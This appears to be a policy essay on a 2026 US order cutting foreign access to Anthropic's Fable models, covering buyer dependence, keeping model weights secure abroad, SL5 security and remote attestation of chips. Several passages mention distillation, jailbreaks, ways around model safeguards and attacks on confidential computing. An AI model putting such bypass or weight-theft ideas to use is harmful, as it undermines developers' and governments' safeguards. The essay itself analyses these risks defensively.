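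The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. If a foreign laboratory can do this, access looks like a slow way of handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing access to the existing rule on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to the human-readable source code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. The possibility of laborious copying is therefore apparently not enough to make something an export.

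That comparison slightly favors Anthropic, since Moonshot apparently needed only weeks to collect useful training data from Fable 5. But copying on that scale takes a huge number of requests. The risk of such copying might justify controls on certain laboratories or suspicious groups of accounts, but it does little to justify cutting off an engineer in Portugal who sends 20 requests a day.

Lutnick's order was broader than the grounds he cited for it. One was a rule against assisting military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national. The other lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

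A court may never rule on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order, but the order ended a week later (The Next Web, 2026). The order's legal weaknesses give buyers little protection, because Anthropic obeyed within hours despite disagreeing with it, and few lawsuits finish in the 18 days it lasted. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

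### What foreign buyers said and what they spent

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for European control of AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics expected users to conclude that OpenAI's and Google's future models could be next, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

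Some of this went too far. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and the fact that Americans also lost access to the models supports his argument. But Washington's intent may matter little to a European company whose software has stopped working.

There is less evidence that the order changed what governments spend. Most of the large programmes that Woodward and Rogoyski describe began earlier, and the European Union launched its "tech sovereignty" initiative at the start of June, before Lutnick's letter.

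| Buyer | Money and plans by mid-2026 | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned for its national AI company, Humain | American technology rules |
| European Union | Target of €200 billion, including four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
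| United Kingdom | £500 million to back domestic AI firms; £1.1 billion hardware plan | Leading American models |

These sums buy less independence than their size suggests. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, estimated that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to DW. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips. The Emirates also had to accept limits on working with China.

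Even Britain, which has strong AI researchers, has far less public computing power than it would need to train a leading model. Its public supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while the computers used to train a leading model draw 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country other than the United States and China is on a credible path to training such models independently.

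They recommend that governments instead buy only enough computers to run open-weight or licensed models for their ministries, power grid and hospitals, which would cost a country tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million more. They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and to practise switching to it.

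A second American supplier would have been enough to replace the lost access in June, because the order applied to only one company. A second American supplier would help much less if the US government restricted all American developers at once. The obvious backup in that case is a Chinese supplier, but many Western ministries would refuse to use one for sensitive work.

### The precedent of Galileo

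Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo. China developed BeiDou and Russia restored its older GLONASS, and together the three spent tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think the mere possibility of a cut-off was enough to make even America's allies pay for their own system.

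The precedent supports a warning in Chicago Policy Review that broad or unpredictable restrictions may push allies to build alternatives or turn to other suppliers. But AI is harder to duplicate than GPS in one important way, because a national AI model would fall behind the leading models within months, while Galileo gave Europe a system that would do roughly the same job for many years.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every eight months. If both trends continued for two years:

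- matching the leaders would cost 3.5 × 3.5 = about 12 times as much as today
- matching today's leaders would take ½ × ½ × ½ = one-eighth of the computing

So a determined government can probably afford an equivalent of the model it has just lost, but it can't easily afford to keep up with newer ones. Europe could also settle for last year's model, which would be good enough for much of its work.

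### How long the buyer has to wait

A cut-off restricts a buyer only until it can get an equivalent. If the buyer plans to replace the lost model with an open-weight one, the wait is roughly:

how far open models lag behind − age of the lost model + time to get the substitute running

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year. Leaving out the time for installation, the wait would be as follows:

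| Age of the lost model | If open models lag by 6 months | If they lag by 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| New | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | None | 3 months |

Fable 5 was new, so a buyer who needed all its abilities could have faced nearly the whole lag. The order lasted 18 days, but if it had continued, it would also have denied foreigners every later version. They would eventually have recovered what they lost in June but stayed about as far behind American users as before.

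The real lag also depends on the task. The British and American testers who tried Kimi K3 on browser flaws in July also tested it on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws on which the model could run code of its choice | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
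| Attempts that completed the network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was still an advance for open models, scoring 32% overall on the browser test against 24% for the best earlier open model. The completion figures are the least reliable, because one success in ten attempts could reflect a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The browser result and the average progress through the network show more clearly that Kimi K3 was not an equal substitute for this kind of work.

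However, ordinary buyers of Fable had less to lose than the table suggests, because the closed models were run without the filters those buyers would have faced. The main losers were vetted security teams abroad that needed a model like Mythos to find holes in their own systems before attackers did. Woodward and Rogoyski think weaker models are good enough for much other defensive work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code.

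These results are from July, and the gap may well have changed since. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it has fluctuated before and could widen again.

The buyer also has to be able to run the substitute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Few hospitals own such hardware. They could rent the chips, but the US government might be able to stop an American rental company from serving them. Building a new data centre could also be slow, because power and cooling equipment can take years to arrive.

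The supply of open models isn't guaranteed. In July, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open models, an association speaking for 179 founders and companies asked officials to regulate the use of open models but not their publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies publicly defended open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the Peterson Institute's analysis of the June order, warn that China could also stop releasing its best models. They advise buyers to download the weights now and keep them, because neither government can easily recall a stored copy.

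### Why a short wait can still hurt

Replacing a hosted model usually takes much less time than replacing a reactor's fuel. But a reactor keeps running on the fuel it has, and a customer has no stock of answers to live on. The time a buyer actually goes without is:

replacement time − time the buyer can continue on what it already has

Bulgaria loaded its first Westinghouse fuel assemblies about 18 months after signing the contract. A similar reactor with one reload in store and a 12-month cycle can run for 12 to 24 months after its fuel supply is cut off. If replacement fuel also took 18 months, the reactor would stand idle for at most six months, and perhaps not at all. A hosted model stops working for the customer as soon as the supplier cuts off access, so a bank that needs three weeks to move its work to another model and test it would go without for three weeks.

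A cut-off prevents misuse better than a fuel embargo because it works faster. If a customer is using a model to hack hospitals, closing its account stops that use at once, while an embargoed reactor may go on producing plutonium for another year. But a fuel embargo gives both governments time to negotiate before the reactor has to shut down. India had to search for a new supplier but never had to shut Tarapur for lack of fuel, whereas Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare.

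Lutnick's June order was also much less selective than a fuel embargo. The United States could stop supplying India with fuel without shutting down its own power stations, but the order cut off American companies from Fable too, which gave them a reason to press for its return. Better identity checks would help a supplier keep out criminals, but they would also let a government cut off foreigners without annoying its own voters. The approved list of 26 June was already a step towards this kind of selective cutoff.

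### Promises a buyer could rely on

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing assurances like those they seek for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and some remedy if the supplier's government breaks its word.

Anthropic is drafting something that could serve as criteria, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It proposes to score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points:

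- how far it takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easily somebody else could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would get a very low score on the first point, because older models could do the same. A scale like this could have shown in June what the two sides disagreed about. But companies are writing the scale for their own models, and it wouldn't stop Commerce from sending another letter.

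A notice period would give the buyer the time that stored fuel gives a reactor operator. Woodward and Rogoyski advise customers to ask for one in their contracts. Anthropic can promise to give notice before it retires a model, but it can't promise to keep serving foreigners after the government forbids it. The government would have to make that promise, and it would surely want an exception for emergencies. Lutnick would probably have called the situation in June an emergency. A narrower promise might be easier to keep, such as letting hospitals and national cybersecurity agencies in allied countries keep using a model for some weeks while the two governments talked.

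That would require an agreement between governments. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts in the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the best models. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* also urges Washington to work with G7 partners instead of surprising them. Even a formal agreement can fail. The United States promised India thirty years of fuel for the Tarapur nuclear plant, but the US Congress changed the law fifteen years into the agreement.

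Buyers can give suppliers more reason to keep their promises. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and they depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. The Netherlands and Taiwan therefore have some leverage, a little like Turkey's at Akkuyu. Most other countries would have to bargain as a group.

Escrow would depend less on trust. In some software contracts, a third party keeps a copy of the program and releases it if the supplier goes out of business. For AI, a trusted body outside the United States could hold a copy of the weights and run the model for customers who lost access through no fault of their own. This body would work like a fuel bank and need a similar rule for deciding who qualifies. It wouldn't have to serve customers for long, since open models might catch up with that version within a year.

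But the United States would have to allow the deposit, and sending weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a foreigner's question. The supplier would also want proof that neither the buyer nor the escrow body could copy the weights.

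## Keeping the weights in the supplier's custody abroad

Some buyers can't let their requests leave the country, even if they trust the supplier. To serve them, the supplier has to put its weights in a country where someone else controls the police and perhaps the data center.

The supplier can encrypt the weights so that a thief who takes the disk can't use them without the key. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and someone who administers the machine or can open it may then be able to copy them. Whether the supplier keeps custody therefore depends on who holds the keys, who administers the machines and who can enter the building.

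### Four ways to run a model in the buyer's country

In their simplest forms, the arrangements divide control like this:

| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Who administers the machines | Who can enter the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-run data centre | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier's staff and, by force, the host's police |
| Trusted local operator | Supplier or operator | Operator | Operator's staff |
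| Sealed system on the buyer's premises | Supplier, through the chips | Supplier's software, with the buyer doing the repairs | Buyer |
| Delivered weights | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |

Some very large supplier-run data centres are planned in the Gulf. Under plans announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) American companies would run the data centres that receive 200,000 of the chips. The deal includes rules on physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement doesn't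 detail these rules or identify who will hold any encryption keys.

If Qatar seized one of these data centres, it might gain less than Turkey would by seizing Akkuyu. Qatar couldn't use the encrypted weights as long as the keys were in the United States and the chips lost their decrypted copies of the weights when the power went off. It could still run an open-weight model on the chips.

The other 100,000 chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. A developer that let QAI host its model would rely on a trusted local operator. The developer would avoid the expense of running its own data centre in Qatar, and Qataris would learn to run one. But staff who work on the machines every day have many chances to look for a weakness, and a national company would find it hard to refuse an order from its own government.

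With a sealed system, the buyer keeps the machines in its own building. Google began selling its Gemini models this way in 2025, on servers that can work without an internet connection. Confidential computing is meant to protect the model by having the chip run software in an area that the machine's owner can't read. The buyer's staff can replace a broken part or switch the system off, but they shouldn't be able to copy the model.

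Finally, the supplier can hand over the weights, as Moonshot did for everybody when it published Kimi K3. A private licence can restrict what a buyer does with its copy, but the supplier depends on the buyer to follow the terms.

Keeping custody of the weights doesn't by itself prevent misuse. A supplier that runs the data centre can check requests, but it gets no records from a sealed system with no outside connection. The supplier can build filters into the sealed software, and the buyer can't remove them if the seal holds. But an intelligence agency that found a way around the filters could use the model for hacking for months without the supplier noticing.

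### Guarding the weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what it would take to stop the most capable governments from stealing model weights. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The hypothetical attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, up to a billion dollars, and several years to spend on the theft. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which is version 0.1, though not all contributors endorse everything in it. The group behind it wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

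The weights would be in a "weight enclave", a small isolated network inside a single building. Every system that needs direct access to the weights, including the machines that answer requests, has to be inside the enclave. The enclave is inside a larger secure network that has no connection to the internet.

Machines in the enclave run only tested, cryptographically signed software. Engineers can't open a programming session on them, so even a trusted employee would have no easy way to write a script that copies the weights. Sensitive operations on the weights or their keys need approval from two people, which the developer can enforce by splitting a key between them.

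The building has to keep people from carrying the weights out by hand, since 1.4 terabytes fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times, and they must escort everyone else, including repair staff. Each entrance has two interlocking doors to stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. The draft also bans wireless devices and requires shielding, because electronic equipment gives off radio signals that a spy could record.

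### Why a slow connection helps

The draft's last safeguard is a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. The limit is built into the hardware, so it still holds if an attacker takes over the software undetected. Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a specific speed, because the right one depends on the size of the model.

Kimi K3 is a useful example because its size is public. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes:

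- 1.4 trillion bytes × 8 = 11.2 trillion bits
- at 1 megabit per second = 11.2 million seconds, or about 130 days
- at 1 gigabit per second = 11,200 seconds, or about three hours

The same limit applies to the answers that customers are paying for. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, or 32 bits. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the choice looks like this:

| Outgoing limit | Time for 1.4 terabytes to leave | Users receiving text at once |
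|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days | 625 |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days | 6,250 |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 62,500 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | 625,000 |

A ministry could manage with the slowest connection, but a national service for schools and hospitals would need one so fast that the supplier would have only hours to notice a theft of the weights. A thief who wanted to stay hidden would have to leave most of the capacity to real users. With a tenth of a one-megabit-per-second connection, the thief would need three and a half years to copy the weights.

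The limit helps less if the thief can shrink the file. Developers often store each parameter in one or two bytes, and a thief might accept a slightly worse model to get a much smaller download. The supplier should therefore calculate the limit from the smallest version that would still be worth stealing. Pictures and video also need far more capacity than text, so legitimate output that includes them is closer in size to the model itself.

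The limit also does not prevent distillation. The Alibaba-affiliated operators collected 28.8 million answers from Claude. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they could all pass through a one-megabit connection in 11 days. A supplier would still have to look for suspicious requests abroad, as it does at home. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from each answer before it leaves the enclave. That would also withhold some of the text most useful for copying a model.

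### Where the defences are weaker abroad

The SL5 draft is meant for a developer's own research network, mainly one where AI does much of the research. It prohibits outside connections, so a data centre that answers requests from customers across Qatar couldn't comply as written. The supplier could still use an enclave, signed software and a limit on outgoing data, but attackers could try to get in through the connection that customers use.

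Personnel rules would also be harder to apply abroad. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough even in its own country, and ask whether governments would have to help. In another country, the supplier would have to rely on local records or send its own people. The draft also follows American rules for secret facilities, which require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open. Abroad, those guards might be under the authority of the government that wanted the weights.

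The chips are the biggest problem for a sealed system. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can protect their memory, but only with help from the separate processor that runs the rest of the machine. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, but the supplier has to worry about these attacks because the buyer has the sealed system to itself for as long as it likes. The draft calls for chips that detect tampering and perhaps erase their contents, but new security features take years to develop.

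Other experts also regard these problems as unsolved. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research what mattered most. Confidential computing for models ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. The report isn't fully independent of the SL5 draft, since Gekker and some of his co-authors contributed to both, and several work for companies that sell AI security services. But they have little reason to exaggerate this gap, because chipmakers would mostly have to close it.

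A sealed system is therefore probably good enough for a bank that does not want to steal the model and would lose a great deal if caught trying, but it is much less convincing protection against a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

### What American law requires

For a few months in 2025, the United States seemed about to make some of this compulsory. In its last days, the Biden administration announced controls on advanced chips and "certain closed artificial intelligence (AI) model weights", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also changed the programme for approving foreign data centres to receive chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence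 “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), and required applicants to meet security conditions.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. The controls on weights remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the controls, so nobody can judge from experience whether they would have worked.

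The threshold would have become outdated in any case. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, as in the estimate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a developer in January 2027 could match a model trained at the threshold in January 2025 with an eighth of the operations, 1.25 × 10^25, and the control would not apply. BIS would have had to keep lowering the threshold or base the control on what a model can do.

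With that category gone, the United States has no export control written specifically for weights, but sending them abroad still has legal consequences. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long treated sending software abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export, unlike remote use of software that stays on an American server. A developer that moves its weights to its own data centre in Qatar therefore probably exports them, even if no Qatari has access to them. It may not need a licence, but BIS can require one for particular users, or by private letter, as it did in June.

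The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concentrates on chips. It requires an exporter to get a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. This is a kind of consent right that still applies to the chips after the sale, much as American consent rights still apply to exported nuclear fuel.

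"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is a small data centre, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for running Kimi K3, so somebody who stole a model of similar size could run it while staying well below the limit.

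The rule also favours American operators. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Exports to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian bank may therefore find it easier to use an American company's data centre in Malaysia than a Malaysian company's.

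### The American AI Exports Program

The US government restricts some exports and promotes others. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to promote exports of the whole American "AI technology stack". Groups of companies could propose complete packages, and American officials would offer the chosen ones to foreign governments and companies. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications when the application period ended, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

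Each package has to cover five layers: hardware, data, models, security and applications. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2026), an American company must lead each group, and no member or subcontractor may belong to a "country of concern". American owners must normally hold at least 51% of the company that owns the model. A foreign "national champion" can supply the model or the hardware layer, which includes data centre services, but only in its home country and only if Commerce decides this is in the American interest. This exception would allow a trusted local operator.

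The rules are much looser about security. The lead company must describe how the group will protect its software and AI systems and which American cybersecurity standards or comparable frameworks it will follow. Commerce considers the answer along with everything else, without a fixed scoring system. The group must also explain who will build, own and operate the package. But the rules don't require the weights to stay in an American company's custody, set a minimum level of protection for them or specify who should hold the keys.

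On 16 November 2026 Commerce named 33 groups, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). One package is from Salesforce, an American business software company. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes it as running on American infrastructure, with AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other companies. A foreign ministry that bought it would presumably get hosted access and never hold the weights.

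The chosen groups get introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of their export licences and help in finding federal finance, but no guarantee of a licence or a customer. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued in June that the programme should serve American foreign policy and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The same reasoning applies to security. Because faster licensing and federal finance are valuable, Commerce could have offered them only to groups that met a definite standard for protecting weights.

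That will be harder in the next phase. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for a single foreign deal, and they need to supply only the layers it requires. A group that sells chips and a model might leave security to the buyer, unless Commerce insists otherwise when it reviews the licence.

### Why custody is harder than take-back

A supplier can collect spent fuel late and still do some good. If Russia collected the fuel from Bushehr tomorrow, it would remove plutonium that Iran could otherwise use. But if an AI supplier retrieved its servers after somebody had copied the weights, the copy would remain, so the supplier has to keep custody of the weights from the first day without a single lapse.

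This makes every additional site more dangerous. Suppose that each foreign site has a 1% chance per year of losing a copy, and that the sites fail independently. Over two years, the chance of at least one loss is:

- with 1 site, 1 − 0.99² = about 2%
- with 10 sites, 1 − 0.99²⁰ = about 18%
- with 50 sites, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = about 63%

The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has a good estimate, but the calculation shows why a supplier that would accept one data centre in Qatar might refuse to put the same model in 50 ministries. The consequences of a loss also spread further than with fuel, because a thief can publish stolen weights for everyone, whereas diverting the plutonium at one reactor doesn't supply other countries too. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help after weights are published,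 but only at the right chokepoints.

Weights, however, need protection for much less time than nuclear material. Plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years, and spent fuel becomes easier to handle as its radioactivity fades. Weights are most worth stealing when they are new. If open-weight models catch up within a year, a connection that delays a thief by 130 days takes away more than a third of the time the stolen model would have been ahead. After a year or two, a leak would add little to what anyone could already download.

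A supplier that has kept custody of the weights throughout can also end the arrangement by erasing the disks and destroying the keys. It does not have to trust the buyer's word that no copy remains. A reactor supplier would have to wait years for the last fuel to cool before it could leave.

### The buyer's case for its own copy

For a buyer, a model in a local data centre can be almost as easy to lose as one in Virginia. If an American supplier holds the keys, an order like the one in June could stop the company from serving foreigners from a data centre in Doha too. Local hosting still keeps the buyer's data in the country and lets local regulators inspect the site.

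A sealed system is somewhat safer for the buyer because, if it needs no contact with the supplier, it can keep running after a cut-off, at least until something breaks. But only a buyer with a usable copy of the weights can move the model to new machines, repair the software on its own and keep the version it has tested for as long as it wants. Such a buyer can also adapt the model to its own language and laws without showing the supplier its data. A hospital or tax office can want the weights for these reasons without planning any misuse.

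Having a copy of the weights also improves the buyer's bargaining position. A country that can run last year's model without the supplier can refuse a bad contract for this year's, much as a reactor operator with two years of fuel in storage can take its time over a price dispute.

The supplier can fairly reply that a buyer with the weights can strip out the safeguards, and that an honest but careless buyer may let them leak. Any leak would also hurt the supplier's business with its other customers. The buyer would have to pay for chips and skilled staff, and its copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

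The buyer's argument is strongest for routine work, where a somewhat older model is good enough, and weakest for the newest models' abilities in hacking and biology. Suppliers could deliver an older model's weights once open-weight models have caught up with it, and keep the newest weights in their own custody. This would add little to the risk of misuse, and it would give the buyer a model to run if the supplier or its government cut off the newer one. A buyer could get much the same protection by downloading a good open-weight model, but the best of those may be Chinese, and the American programme won't support packages that include Chinese models.

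## Checking distant hardware and making permission expire

A supplier that puts an encrypted model in someone else's building has to decide remotely whether to send the key. With remote attestation, it can first require a signed report from the chip showing what software the machine is running. If permission to use the model also expires, the supplier can decide again at each renewal. Parts of this are already on sale, but the strictest versions exist only as designs.

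### What the chip signs

Suppose a hospital in Lisbon has bought a sealed server with an encrypted model on it. The chipmaker built a secret signing key into the chip at the factory and certified the public key that matches it. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one. When the hospital switches the server on, four things happen:

1. The supplier's key server sends the chip a fresh random number, *r*.
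2. The chip measures its software by calculating a hash, *h*. This is a short number computed from the whole of the software, and changing a single character gives a completely different hash.
3. The chip joins the two numbers, signs them with its secret key and sends the result back.
4. The supplier checks the reply and, if it is satisfactory, sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Written out, with ‖ for joining two numbers end to end, the chip sends:

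- the message *m* = *r* ‖ *h*
- the signature *s* = Sign(secret key, *m*)

The supplier accepts the reply only if all of these are true:

- *s* is a valid signature on *m* under the chip's public key, and the chipmaker hasn't revoked that key;
- *r* is the number the supplier sent a moment ago;
- *h* is on the supplier's list of approved software.

The signature prevents somebody from making up a report on an ordinary computer, and the random number prevents them from saving a good report on Monday, changing the software on Tuesday and sending Monday's report again. A real system would also put a one-time public key in the message, which the supplier would use to encrypt the reply so that nobody who intercepted it could read it.

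Confidential computing protects the weights once the key arrives. The chip decrypts them only inside a protected area and encrypts whatever leaves it, so an administrator who copied the server's memory would get unreadable data. The same protection can also hide the hospital's patient records from the supplier.

Google already sells a service of this kind. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models in protected areas on the company's own chips.

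Large models are harder to protect because they run on many chips at once. Kimi K3 needs at least 64, and every connection between them would have to be encrypted. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that confidential computing on AI chips didn't yet cover work spread over several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would, and Amazon was developing network cards to encrypt all the traffic between its servers.

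Researchers have shown that an attacker with physical access can defeat this protection on several manufacturers' chips, and the manufacturers have generally replied that they don't promise protection against physical attacks. The supplier can stop trusting an attacked chip only if it learns of the attack, and by then the weights may already have been stolen.

### What a good report proves

A good report proves that a genuine chip is running approved software. That software can include the supplier's misuse filters. A buyer that removed them would change the software's hash and lose access to the key.

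The report doesn't show what the user is doing with the software. A hospital testing its own network and an intelligence agency breaking into that network could run the same software, with the same hash. A correct hash also doesn't mean that the software is free of flaws. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, the flaw is in the approved version, and the supplier has to take that version off its list and get every buyer to update.

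Nvidia includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its data-centre chips. The customer installs a small program that collects signed measurements from each chip, and Nvidia compares them with reference values recorded when it built the chip's firmware. Nvidia explained in May 2026 that the customer sees a pass or a fail. A supplier that wanted to release model weights after a chip passes would need its own key server. Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor the older H100 but can't attest it.

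The closest nuclear counterparts are the seals and cameras with which the IAEA watches over fuel between visits.

| | IAEA seals and cameras | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Somebody opening a container or moving fuel | A change in the software on a known chip |
| How often | About every 90 days for the cameras at Bushehr | Daily or on demand in Nvidia's service |
| Who checks | An international agency | The chipmaker or the model's supplier |
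| What it misses | Undeclared sites | Unregistered chips and stolen copies of the weights |
| After a bad result | The agency reports it to governments | The supplier can withhold the key |

Attestation is faster than an IAEA inspection, and it can lead directly to a refusal, which the IAEA has no power to impose. But an inspector who walks through a plant may notice something nobody thought to measure, while attestation covers only what goes into the hash. The buyer also has less reason to trust the result, because Nvidia would be certifying its own chips with its own keys, whereas the IAEA doesn't sell reactors.

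Both systems also work only if someone knows what there is to check. A data centre full of smuggled chips would escape attestation, just as Iraq's undeclared sites escaped IAEA inspection.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Attestation identifies a chip but not the country it is in. To find that out, the supplier can time the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

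greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server that sent the message. Someone cheating with a radio link, which carries signals about 50% faster, could stretch this to 1,500 kilometres. The chip has to sign the server's random number, so a computer near the server can't answer in the chip's place.

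Someone can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look much nearer than it is. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is close to where it should be. If the chip fails the check, the supplier can't tell whether it has moved or the network was slow. If it has moved, the check doesn't show where.

How useful this is depends on how far the server is from China. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. With a server in Hanoi, about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, the chip would have to respond within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network equipment could easily use up that time.

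The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to detect most smuggling across borders, but not a move from an approved data centre to a warehouse across town.

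Fleet Intelligence estimates location from this kind of delay and from other data the servers send, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, under pressure over smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no starting date. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, a third of the number that Qatar may receive through 2028.

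The program only reads data and can't change how a chip works, so a smuggler can leave it off and the chip will still run. Nvidia then has to notice that the chip isn't reporting. If 1% of the 100,000 chips were offline on an ordinary day because of repairs and network faults, the 64 needed for a model like Kimi K3 would be hard to spot among those 1,000. They would be easier to spot after a month, when most of the others had come back online. Nvidia also visits customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

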